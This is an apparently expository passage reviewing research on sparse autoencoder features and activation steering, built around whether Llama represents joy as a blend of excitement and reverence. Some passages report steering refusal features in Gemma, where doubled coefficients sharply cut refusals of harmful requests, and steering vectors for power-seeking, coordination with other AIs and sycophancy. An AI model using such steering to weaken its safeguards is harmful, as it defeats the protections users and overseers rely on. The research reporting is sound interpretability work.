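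Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each original text and subtracting the activations afterwards. For joy, this gives the coefficients $\bar z_{i,e} - \bar z_i$ from the earlier formula for an averaged emotion vector, and these can be negative. The SAE then only processes the kind of activity it was trained on. This method is better, though each of its two reconstructions can introduce error, and Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested it. It could show whether excitement and reverence are prominent in Llama's averaged vector for joy, but the result would still be a list of entries from one dictionary.

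### Which emotions count as basic

Psychologists face a version of this problem too. Robert Plutchik proposed in 1980 that people have eight basic emotions, including joy, and that other emotions are blends of these. In his scheme, hope is anticipation plus trust, and anxiety is anticipation plus fear.

Guo and Choi (2021), in *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning*, tried to recover such blends from text. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognize 32 emotions in short descriptions of everyday situations, and averaged its internal vectors for each emotion. They then took Plutchik's eight emotions as given and looked for the pair that best matched each of the other 24:

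$$r_c \approx w\, r_i + (1-w)\, r_j, \qquad 0.1 \le w \le 0.9.$$

Here $r_c$ is the vector for the complex emotion, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the vectors for the two basic ones, and $w$ sets how much each contributes. The cosine between the two sides measures how well they match, and it is 1 if they point the same way.

| Emotion | Best pair | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 50% anticipating, 50% joyful | 0.95 |
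| Furious | 90% angry, 10% trusting | 0.98 |
| Lonely | 20% afraid, 80% sad | 0.33 |
| Guilty | 10% trusting, 90% sad | 0.07 |
| Nostalgic | 10% anticipating, 90% joyful | 0.04 |

Excitement is made partly of joy here, while in Llama's SAE joy is made partly of excitement. These results are compatible, because if excitement is halfway between anticipation and joy, then joy is twice excitement minus anticipation. The equation doesn't determine which emotion is basic. Guo and Choi made that choice themselves when they adopted Plutchik's list, so "excited" could not be an ingredient and nobody tried to build "joyful" from anything else.

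SAEs narrow the choice somewhat because their activations cannot be negative. An SAE could represent joy as excitement plus reverence, but not excitement as joy minus reverence. This constraint comes from the SAE, however, and the model's own layers can subtract.

A high cosine also doesn't guarantee a meaningful blend. Fury matches a blend of anger and trust, though it doesn't contain trust, because it is close to anger and the formula requires at least 10% of a second emotion. The failures are more informative. No pair comes close to guilt or nostalgia, so a model's vectors don't automatically fit any scheme of blends a researcher proposes. Nostalgia also has a single feature of its own in Llama. However, these failures apply only to positive mixtures of two emotions from a list of eight, and a longer list might succeed. Guo and Choi also studied how a model classifies emotions and did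 not steer it, so their blends describe similarity, not what would produce an emotion.

### Looking for the same features in other dictionaries

If joy is missing because of an accident in training one SAE, it should turn up in others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this kind of accident happens. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting values differed. They took one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each of its features. If $X_i$ is that number for feature $i$, the estimated probability that the feature reappears is

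$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

They call a feature stable if this is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs, such as the one for Llama, keep a fixed number of the most active features. JumpReLU SAEs, such as the one for Gemma, learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
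|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The TopK SAEs have about two to three times as many unstable features as JumpReLU SAEs that reconstruct the activity equally well. These figures are for a small, old model and can't be applied directly to Llama, but they are another reason not to attribute the difference between Llama and Gemma to the models alone. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

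Most of what the SAEs reconstruct comes from the stable features. The unstable ones together occupy much the same region of the space in every SAE, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset of 100 known features. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 nearly every time. For the 20, they found the plane but divided it differently in each run, and a given feature reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

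Emotions might well be crowded together like this, since their vectors share so much, most obviously valence. Two SAEs trained on the same activity in the same model could then learn different pairs, one excitement and reverence, the other joy and reverence. The plane containing all three would recur in both SAEs. The question of which emotions Llama "really" uses might then have no answer, or at least none that an SAE could give.

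The natural test is to train several SAEs on the instruction-tuned Llama, with different random starts and dictionary sizes, and repeat the search for joy in each. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several sizes. If excitement and reverence appeared in nearly all of these SAEs and joy in none, Presa and Oliveira's claim would be much stronger, especially since SAEs tend to learn combinations as single features. If joy appeared in about half of them, its absence from the present dictionary would mean very little. A joy feature that appeared only in the largest SAEs would be the hardest result to interpret, because it could be a true feature that the smaller ones had missed or a combination that the larger ones had room for. A meta-SAE might help to decide.

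The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 for matching features is too loose for this test. If the excitement and reverence directions are at right angles, the joy vector has length $\sqrt{8^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 9.2$, and its cosine with excitement is $8/9.2 \approx 0.87$. A joy feature in another SAE that pointed exactly along this vector would therefore count as another copy of excitement. *Aligned Training* (2026) averages the closest cosines over the whole dictionary, which is useful for comparing SAEs but would hide a difference in one feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter measure, in which two features match only if their encoder directions agree as well. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, so this measure could help separate joy from excitement. A better test would be to steer with each matched feature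 and have judges read the scenes.

Agreement between SAEs is limited evidence because they all share a training objective. In the toy models, SAEs with different random starts repeatedly learned the same wrong combinations. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features recur when the SAEs are trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic descriptions of those features can still be convincing. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a plausible label that a feature reflects something the model has learned, but it can't show that the feature is one of the model's basic units.

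A test that doesn't require a dictionary entry for joy would use the averaged vector. Let $\bar v$ be the average for joyful stories in Llama, and let $P$ be the projection onto the plane that contains the excitement and reverence directions. Then

$$\bar v = P\bar v + (I-P)\bar v.$$

One could steer separately with the part in the plane of the excitement and reverence directions and with the remainder, both scaled to the same length. If Llama produces joy by combining excitement and reverence, the part in the plane should produce joyful scenes and the remainder should not. If the remainder also produces joy, Llama can produce joy without either direction, whatever the SAE's dictionary contains.

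## Whether the effects of separate features add up

Even if excitement and reverence were stable features of Llama, we still wouldn't know whether their effects on the text add up. Ma and colleagues made the most direct measurement of this kind by removing features that were already active in a model and checking how well the features' separate effects predicted the result of removing several at once.

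### Removing features in random combinations

The procedure starts with a prompt that stops just before a revealing word, such as a sentence that breaks off before its verb. Ma and colleagues run an SAE on the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and pick the 16 features with the largest activations. Each feature contributes $z_i d_i$, its activation times its decoder direction. For any subset $S$ of the 16, they keep the features in $S$ and subtract the contributions of the others:

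$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i.$$

Everything else in the stream stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives back the model's original activity. The later layers then run on $h(S)$, and the researchers record a score $g(S)$ for the behaviour. For the missing verb, the score compares the logits of the correct and incorrect forms. (A logit is the raw number that the model assigns to a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities.)

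Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, too many to run for every prompt. The researchers sample 384 of them, giving each feature an even chance of staying each time, and use 256 to fit an additive model:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i.$$

The additive model has 17 coefficients, one for each of the 16 features and a constant. The pairwise model adds 120 more, one for each pair of features, which applies only when both features are present. The remaining 128 subsets test how well each model predicts combinations it has not seen. This test is needed because a model with 137 coefficients can fit the data more closely than one with 17, even if the features do not interact.

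### What an additive model misses

Ma and colleagues measure the failure of additivity with the SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR. Let $g_r$ be the best possible model with terms for groups of up to $r$ features, and let $\bar g$ be the average score. Then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{average of } (g - g_r)^2}{\text{average of } (g - \bar g)^2},$$

with both averages over all the subsets. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is therefore the share of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add exactly, and 1 if the additive model does no better than always predicting the average.

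With only two features, the subsets are the four conditions of the two-by-two design, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{c^2}{16V},$$

where $c$ is the interaction contrast and $V$ is the variance of the four scores. The table works through three simple cases.

| Response | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Best additive predictions | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
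| Joint-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −¼, ¼, ¼, ¾ | 1/3 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |

In the joint-only case, an additive model can explain two thirds of the variance in the score, even though neither feature can produce the behaviour alone. The average score is ¼ and the variance is 3/16. The best additive model is off by ¼ on every subset, so its mean squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance. It fits this well because half of the subsets that contain A also contain B. The average score is therefore ½ when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and the additive model uses that difference as A's effect.

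In the exclusive-or case, the behaviour appears with either feature alone but not with both. Adding A raises the score if B is absent and lowers it by the same amount if B is present, so A has no effect when averaged over the two cases. The same is true of B, so the additive model predicts the same score for every combination of the two features.

The same arithmetic applies to the recipe for joy in Llama, where excitement and reverence together got all 15 votes. If unsteered scenes and both single features got no votes, the residual would be 1/3. If excitement alone got six votes, which would still count as a failure, the residual would drop to about 0.13, and the additive model would explain most of the variance.

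For larger sets of features, Ma and colleagues prove that the residual splits exactly into interactions between groups of features. When each feature has an even chance of staying,

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{|B| > r}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{|B|}\left(\overline{\Delta_B g}\right)^2.$$

The sum runs over every group $B$ of more than $r$ features. For a pair, $\Delta_B g$ is the interaction contrast with a given set of other features present, and the bar is the average over all such sets. In the proof, each feature has the code +1 when present and −1 when absent, and each group's code is the product of its features' codes. Because features are present or absent independently, the codes of different groups are uncorrelated, so each group accounts for a separate part of the variance.

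Averaging over other features can hide an interaction between two features. If A and B reinforce each other when C is present and suppress each other by the same amount when C is absent, their interaction averages to zero. It then appears in the term for A, B and C together.

A small residual is also compatible with a joint-only effect. Suppose that 14 of the 16 features each raise the score by 1 on their own, and that the other two raise it by 1 only when both are present. The residual is

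$$\frac{1/16}{3/16 + 14/4} \approx 0.017.$$

The additive model explains more than 98% of the variance, even though combining one pair of features in the set produces an effect that neither has alone and that is as large as any single feature's effect. Finding it requires looking at the coefficient for that pair.

SAR also doesn't test whether a feature's effect scales with its strength. Each feature is either fully present or absent, so its effect could be nonlinear or even reverse at intermediate strengths without changing the residual. A residual of zero would support adding these features together at the strengths tested, but it wouldn't support Olah's second tenet, that a longer vector means more of the same thing.

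### Results for features already in use

The main experiments tested six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun for the person in a biography, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and comparing two numbers. None of these is an emotion or a style, and the score depends only on the next token, whereas joy has to develop over a whole scene.

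The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, including those from other layers and four smaller models. This is expected, because the later layers are not affine. Rounding error does not explain it, since a control with a purely linear score gave residuals below $10^{-12}$. The size of the residual is more informative than its sign. At the main layer in each of the three models, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance.

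Ma and colleagues then asked whether SAE features are special in this respect, or whether any way of dividing the same activity would do as well. They took the 16 contributions on each prompt and rotated them into 16 new vectors. Each new vector is a mixture of the old ones, but together they span the same space and have the same total. With $D$ as the matrix of contributions, the rotated set is

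$$D' = DQ, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}.$$

The condition $Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ keeps the total unchanged. A rotation also preserves the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so removing random subsets disturbs the stream by the same amount on average before and after the rotation. A difference in the residual therefore can't come from interventions being stronger on average.

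The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of main model and behaviour, but the gap varied a great deal.

| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Rotated vectors | Prompts where SAE was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, copying a name | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
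| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The advantage almost disappears in the last row, but the overall pattern is still good evidence that an SAE's dictionary is not just an arbitrary way to divide the model's activity. Any vector can be written as a sum of two others, but some ways of dividing it make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

This is a reason to treat excitement and reverence as units, but it can also be a reason not to. If the best units are those whose effects add, a strong interaction between two features suggests that the dictionary may be missing a third, possibly a direction for joy that Llama's SAE failed to learn.

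The residual was also lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons. When Mistral copied a name, for example, it fell from 0.177 to 0.020. The residual for rotated vectors also fell in eight of the nine, so the decline probably occurs partly because fewer layers remain in which features can interact.

Llama was less regular, with a residual for comparing numbers of 0.323 at layer 8, 0.130 at layer 16, 0.056 at layer 21 and 0.215 at layer 27. Presa and Oliveira steered Llama at layer 15, so interactions there may be larger than those measured at layer 21.

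A more accurate SAE does not necessarily have features whose effects add better. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. They counted how often an additive model wrongly predicted whether a combination would score above or below the original activity. Across prompts, the correlation between this error rate and the residual was 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour, while its correlation with the SAE's reconstruction error was −0.11 to −0.01.

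### What pairs add

A researcher choosing the best combination of features needs to rank the combinations correctly more than to predict their exact scores. Ma and colleagues measure this with rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores of the unseen subsets, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. The additive model averaged 0.9782 across 18 cases, each pairing a language model with a behaviour. Adding terms for pairs of features improved rank fidelity in all 18 and raised the average to 0.9959.

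The paper also proves that the residual limits how badly the best additive model can misorder subsets. The model can put two subsets in the wrong order only if its error on the difference between their scores is at least as large as the true difference. Large reversals therefore require large errors, which SAR already counts. The bound applies to a measure that gives more weight to reversals between subsets with very different scores, so the measure can be small even when there are many harmless reversals between near ties.

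Including pairs improves only modestly on the additive model's score of 0.98, but it matters more for choosing a combination. The subset that the additive model predicts will score highest falls short of the best unseen subset by an average of 2.7% of the range between the best and worst unseen subsets. For the pairwise model, the average shortfall is 0.5%. In Llama's pronoun test, the pairwise model also predicted the wrong sign of the change for fewer subsets, 6.1% compared with 10.0% for the additive model.

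The pairwise model's advantage over the additive model doesn't come only from its extra coefficients. Ma and colleagues replaced its 120 pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen terms for groups of three features. The pairwise model ordered the unseen subsets better than the typical replacement in all 18 cases. Much of what the additive model misses therefore comes from interactions between two features, which researchers can estimate without testing every possible combination.

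The sizes of the remaining residuals are less certain. Fitting a model to a limited sample introduces error, which increases the measured residual. This affects the pairwise model most because it estimates 137 coefficients from only 256 subsets. When the researchers increased the fitting sample from 224 to 256 subsets, the pairwise residual changed by about 21%, while the model's rank fidelity barely changed. They therefore trust the comparison between models more than the exact size of the pairwise residual.

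### Adding features

Removing active features is a good way to test an explanation in terms of separate features. Steering usually adds features instead. Ma and colleagues did this in a further experiment, using 16 features for Llama 3.1 8B from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025).

To find such features, Cho and colleagues record SAE activations while a model answers test questions and correlate each feature's activation with whether the answer was correct. They select the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. Its coefficient is the average activation on correct answers:

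$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} z_{i,j},$$

where $C$ is the set of correctly answered questions. The coefficient therefore reflects how active the feature normally is when the model succeeds.

Ma and colleagues added 1,024 different combinations of these features and measured the accuracy of each on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects. They used half of the combinations to fit the models and half to test them.

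| Model of the combined effect | Variance unexplained | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| With pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The additive model left almost two thirds of the variance unexplained, compared with a few percent when the same researchers removed active features. Testing steering features one at a time and adding up the gains would therefore predict their combined effect badly. Including pairs of features in the model helps considerably but still leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, some of it because of fitting error.

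The results also varied widely by subject. The additive model left 0.22 unexplained in engineering but 0.92 in chemistry, where the pairwise model reduced this to 0.57. In five subjects, including law and physics, the pairwise model predicted unseen combinations worse than the additive one, probably because it fitted noise in the sample. Each subject had 100 questions, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by a percentage point.

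It is tempting to conclude that adding features causes more interaction than removing them. One plausible reason is that steering can push the activity further from where it normally is. For small changes, one can approximate any smooth score by its slope and curvature. If steering adds $ta$ and $tb$, where $t$ sets the strength of both, the interaction contrast is approximately

$$t^2\,a^\top H b,$$

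where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The separate effects grow roughly in proportion to $t$, while the interaction grows with $t^2$. Halving the strength should then cut the interaction to a quarter but the separate effects only to a half. In line with this, Ma and colleagues found that subtracting only half of each removed contribution lowered the additive residual in eight of nine cases.

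Even this approximation fails at higher strengths. Cho and colleagues multiplied all the coefficients for a set of refusal features in Gemma 2 2B by the same factor and counted how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests.

| Multiple of normal coefficients | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% |
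| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% |

Doubling the coefficients, which is the same as adding the whole set of vectors twice, lowered refusals of harmful requests to well below the unsteered rate. If effects added, the second copy would have raised refusals by another 14 percentage points. Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's collapse.

The MMLU-Pro experiment also differs from the removal experiments in that its 16 features belong to 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. A vector added at layer 12 changes the output of the layers after it, and so changes the activations that every later steering vector is added to. This did not happen in the removal experiments, where all the features were at the same layer.

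The score also differs, because a question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit. Like the pass mark in the invented joy ratings, this threshold can make additive effects on the logits look like an interaction. Averaging over many questions partly reduces the threshold's effect.

Finally, the residual is a share of the variance, so it can be large because the additive effects are small. When Cho and colleagues tested their selected features on MMLU-Pro with Llama, only 5 of 31 improved the results. If most of the features do little for accuracy by themselves, even modest interactions can make up most of the variance.

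The experiment therefore shows that additive predictions can fail badly for a realistic steering method, but it does not show that adding features causes the failure. Testing this would require adding and removing the same features at the same layer and measuring the same logits both times.

The recipe for joy shares some of these complications. It adds vectors at strengths chosen to change the text, and the judges' yes/no votes have a threshold, as accuracy does. But it involves only two or three features at a single layer. In a smaller run of the MMLU-Pro experiment, the additive residual was 0.26 with six features and 0.79 with 20, so the result for 16 features is probably a poor guide to how two features combine. These estimates are rough, since the residual for 16 features was 0.78 in that run and 0.64 in the main one.

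### Products in the activity itself

The interactions measured so far arise in the layers after the intervention, but the activity at a single layer may already be more than a sum of features. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that a model's activity encodes both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, surprise would produce joy when combined with a birthday and anxiety when combined with a diagnosis. If this is right, an ordinary SAE would miss part of the activity, because its decoder can only add features together.

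Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, then trained a second network to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This network has a linear part, which is another weighted sum of the features, and a nonlinear part built from products of two features:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\right] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, f_i f_j.$$

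Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is a vector the network learns for that feature, and vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The sum is zero unless at least two features are active, so it is a natural way to represent combinations.

The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from its linear part and only 4.5% from products of features. The linear part adds another weighted sum of the same features, which in effect adjusts the decoder, so most of the improvement is not evidence for integration.

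Training the SAE and the second network together gave a larger improvement, 41.3%. Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activity. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9% and the products alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained only about one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges this overlap and suggests that most of the computation between features may be of low order.

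Claflin also ran an experiment on emotion and style, using texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE on the inner activity of the second network to find features for combinations. One of its 7,500 features, number 4022, responded very differently to the four kinds of text. Claflin fixed this feature at values between −4 and 4 times its normal level and measured how the logits of four groups of words changed.

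| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "perhaps", "therefore" | "profoundly", "devastated" |
| Casual | "yeah", "basically" | "totally", "literally" |

The casual, emotional words moved in the opposite direction to the others, and the interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant ($F = 5.06$, $p = 0.027$). There was no such effect for a feature that did not respond to the four kinds of text, or for changes to the linear part of the network.

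This result shows that changing one feature affects four word groups in a way that does not split into separate formality and emotion effects. That is suggestive, but formality and emotion here describe the words being scored, and the intervention changed only one feature. Testing for an effect that appears only when features are combined would take a two-by-two design, which compares steering with a formality feature, an emotion feature, both, and neither.

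The evidence is also weak. The interaction effects were no larger than 0.0007, and a $p$-value of 0.027 is not strong for a feature selected from thousands. Each group had so few words that the result could depend on peculiarities of words such as "literally", which often expresses emphasis more than emotion. Claflin found the feature hard to interpret, because the tokens that most strongly activated it and similar features were punctuation marks and words such as "that".

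### A decoder with interaction terms

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put products directly into the SAE's decoder. Their encoder is the usual one, but the reconstruction is

$$h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,q_{ij} + \lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\,r_{ijk}.$$

Each pair of features has its own vector $q_{ij}$, which has an effect only when both features are active, and each group of three has a vector $r_{ijk}$. Training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both weights are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

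The main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can represent the company with a single feature, which hides any connection to stars and coffee. It can also use a star feature and a coffee feature, but the result would look the same as for a text that merely mentions both. A PolySAE can keep the two features and add a third vector for their combination. The star feature's contribution then depends on whether the coffee feature is active.

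An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million feature pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. Koromilas and colleagues therefore build all the pair vectors for GPT-2 from 64 shared directions. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but unrelated pairs have to share directions.

Individual features from PolySAEs trained on four models were better than those from ordinary SAEs at identifying properties of a text, such as its topic or language. F1 scores were about 8% higher on average. For one type of SAE, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma 2 2B.

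Reconstruction did not improve in the same way. For that type of SAE, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on GPT-2 and from 1.59 to 1.65 on Gemma. Koromilas and colleagues fairly call these errors comparable, but the lack of improvement weakens the case that the models' activity contains products of features. A PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, so if such products were common and large, it should reconstruct the activity noticeably better. The results fit better with the idea that the extra terms help the SAE learn clearer features.

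Koromilas and colleagues argue that the pair terms capture real composition because their strength has a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features are active together. For comparison, they use the covariance between features in an ordinary SAE, which has a correlation of 0.82 with joint activity. Covariance is itself calculated from how features vary together, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. The low correlation rules out the simplest alternative, that the pair terms merely reflect how often features are active together, but it doesn't show that they capture meaning.

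In a test of meaning, GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 feature pairs with noticeable interaction terms on how well they matched the concept that the two features imply together. About 12% scored above 0.9. The model's input included each feature's typical tokens and passages where both were active, but nothing about the pair's vector. A passage where features for Canada and oil are both active, for example, will often be about Canadian oil, regardless of what the decoder does with the pair.

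The steering experiment is more relevant to the question of joint effects. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 combined concepts, wrote 12 prompts for each and steered GPT-2 with the two features for that concept. For a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the unsteered model wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership. When steered with the features for Canada and oil from an ordinary SAE, it wrote about the Trans Mountain pipeline. With the corresponding PolySAE features, it wrote about Keystone XL, the intended answer. Across the 324 prompts, steering with PolySAE features moved the target word up the model's ranking of next tokens in 71% of cases and down in only three.

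They present this as evidence that the learned interaction directions steer the model, but they added only $d_i + d_j$, the sum of two decoder directions, without the pair vector $q_{ij}$. Any composition must therefore have happened in GPT-2's later layers, as with joy in Llama. They also did not compare this with steering by each feature alone. The Canada feature might have been enough, since the prompt already mentions a cross-border pipeline.

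To test whether the missing pair vector matters for joy, one could train a PolySAE on Llama and examine the pair vector for excitement and reverence. If it is large and active in joyful text, Llama's natural joy contains something that the present recipe leaves out. If steering with that vector alone produces joy, then joy has its own direction, and an ordinary SAE missed it because the direction appears only when the excitement and reverence features are both active.

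## How several features or traits are steered at once, and when they interfere

In the engineering sense, compositional steering means trying to produce several known traits in one answer, such as warmth and honesty, or German and brevity. Interference occurs when one steering vector weakens or changes the effect of another.

"Interference" covers both interactions between steering vectors and a vector's side effects on the other trait. Side effects can occur even when all the effects are additive. A researcher can predict side effects, but not interactions, by testing each vector alone.

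### When directions overlap

Take two vectors $u$ and $w$ of length one with a cosine of 0.6. Adding both at strength 1 shifts the residual stream along $u$ by

$$(u + w)\cdot u = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6,$$

and by the same amount along $w$. Each trait gets 60% more than the researcher intended. Adding $u$ and subtracting $w$ gives shifts of only 0.4 and −0.4.

One can correct for this by solving for the coefficients. To shift the stream by exactly 1 along each vector, both coefficients should be 0.625. To raise one trait by 1 and lower the other by 1, they should be 2.5 and −2.5. The total vector is then about 2.2 long, compared with 1.1 for raising both. Raising one of two similar traits while lowering the other therefore takes stronger steering, which is more likely to damage the text.

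Real traits can overlap even more. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, and scored its answers to multiple-choice questions. The vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of 0.87. With the power vector alone, the power-seeking score rose until the coefficient reached about 0.5, then fell. If the two vectors are equally long, adding both at 0.5 moves the stream about 0.94 along the power direction, well past the peak. Overlapping vectors can therefore interact when the response to a single vector is nonlinear.

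With the coordination vector at full strength, adding the power vector at full strength cut the coordination score to half its peak, and subtracting the power vector cut the score to about a fifth.

In their main example, they wanted a model for therapy that was warm but not sycophantic, so they subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the interaction contrast from the two-by-two design in the last column.

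| Trait measured | Neither | Less sycophancy | More warmth | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 6.0 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | −1.0 |

The two vectors' effects on warmth add almost exactly, although Ogasawara and colleagues describe the combination's low warmth score as interference. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector is too weak to make up the loss. This failure could have been predicted by measuring both traits while steering with each vector alone.

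### One layer or several

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add their weighted sum at one layer. This requires no training beyond what produced the separate vectors, but it assumes that a strength chosen for one vector alone still works when the others are added. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with five behaviours: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They tested all eight combinations of taking the sum or the mean, weighting the vectors or not, and adding or subtracting the result.

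At layer 15, the merged vectors had a substantial effect in the intended direction only for myopia. None kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking, and several moved the answers about immigration the wrong way.

Some of this is dilution. Averaging five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its strength, so each would have a weak effect even if the vectors did not affect one another. Dilution can't explain the reversed answers about immigration, but overlap could, if the other four vectors together pointed against the immigration vector.

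van der Weij and colleagues then added each vector at its own layer, from layer 11 to layer 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as well as they had alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and erratic, and sycophancy had not responded even to its own vector. This became the usual evidence for using separate layers, but the comparison was uneven. They tried 81 overall strengths for the separate layers and only eight fixed versions of the merged vector.

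Even when vectors are added at separate layers, each later vector is added to activity that the earlier ones have already changed, as with the features that Ma and colleagues spread over 16 layers. Van der Weij and colleagues expected this to cause interactions of its own.

### Setting a level instead of adding

Adding a vector moves the activity by the same amount wherever it starts, so a reply that is already warm gets as much extra warmth as a cold one. Clamping sets a feature to a chosen level $c$ instead. For an SAE feature with current activation $z_i$, this means

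$$h \leftarrow h + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Ogasawara and colleagues do something similar with averaged vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + (t - u\cdot h)\,u,$$

where $t$ is the wanted position along $u$. Applying this twice has the same effect as applying it once. It requires no further training, and it assumes that a given position along $u$ produces a given level of the trait, whatever else is in the stream.

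When the vectors overlap, the result depends on the order in which the traits are set. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, starting from zero and setting the position along $u$ to 1 also moves the position along $w$ to 0.6. Setting the position along $w$ to 1 then adds only $0.4w$, which raises the position along $u$ to 1.24. The trait set last is exact, and the other overshoots, though by less than with plain addition.

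To measure interference, Ogasawara and colleagues held one trait's strength fixed, varied the other's, and calculated the standard deviation of the fixed trait's score. For trait pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, the standard deviation averaged 1.51 with addition. When they set positions instead, it was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last.

Part of this improvement may come from gentler steering. In the basic formulas, going from −1 to 1 shifts the activity twice as far with addition as with setting a position. The experiments used a rescaled range for each trait, so it is hard to tell how much gentler steering contributed.

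They also proposed removing the dependence on order by describing the activity in coordinates where each trait vector lies along its own axis, then setting all the coordinates at once. The standard deviation was then 0.83 in either order. This is more even than plain setting, but plain setting gives a lower average over the two traits, about 0.67.

They call this orthogonalization, but the axes are at right angles only in the new coordinates. Adding $\delta$ to the coordinate for $u$ and converting back gives $h + \delta u$, which is ordinary steering, and the vectors added to the activations still have a cosine of 0.6. The change of coordinates can only affect how much of each vector to add. Ogasawara and colleagues report that it raised warmth from 30% to 42% even with plain addition, where it should have no effect. That gain presumably comes from some other difference, such as the steering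 strengths.

### Vectors at nearly right angles

If overlap were the only cause of interference, vectors already at right angles should combine without interfering. The wealth-seeking results in the same study allow a rough check, because the measured trait stays the same while the trait paired with it changes.

| Partner of wealth-seeking | Cosine | Standard deviation, adding | Standard deviation, new coordinates |
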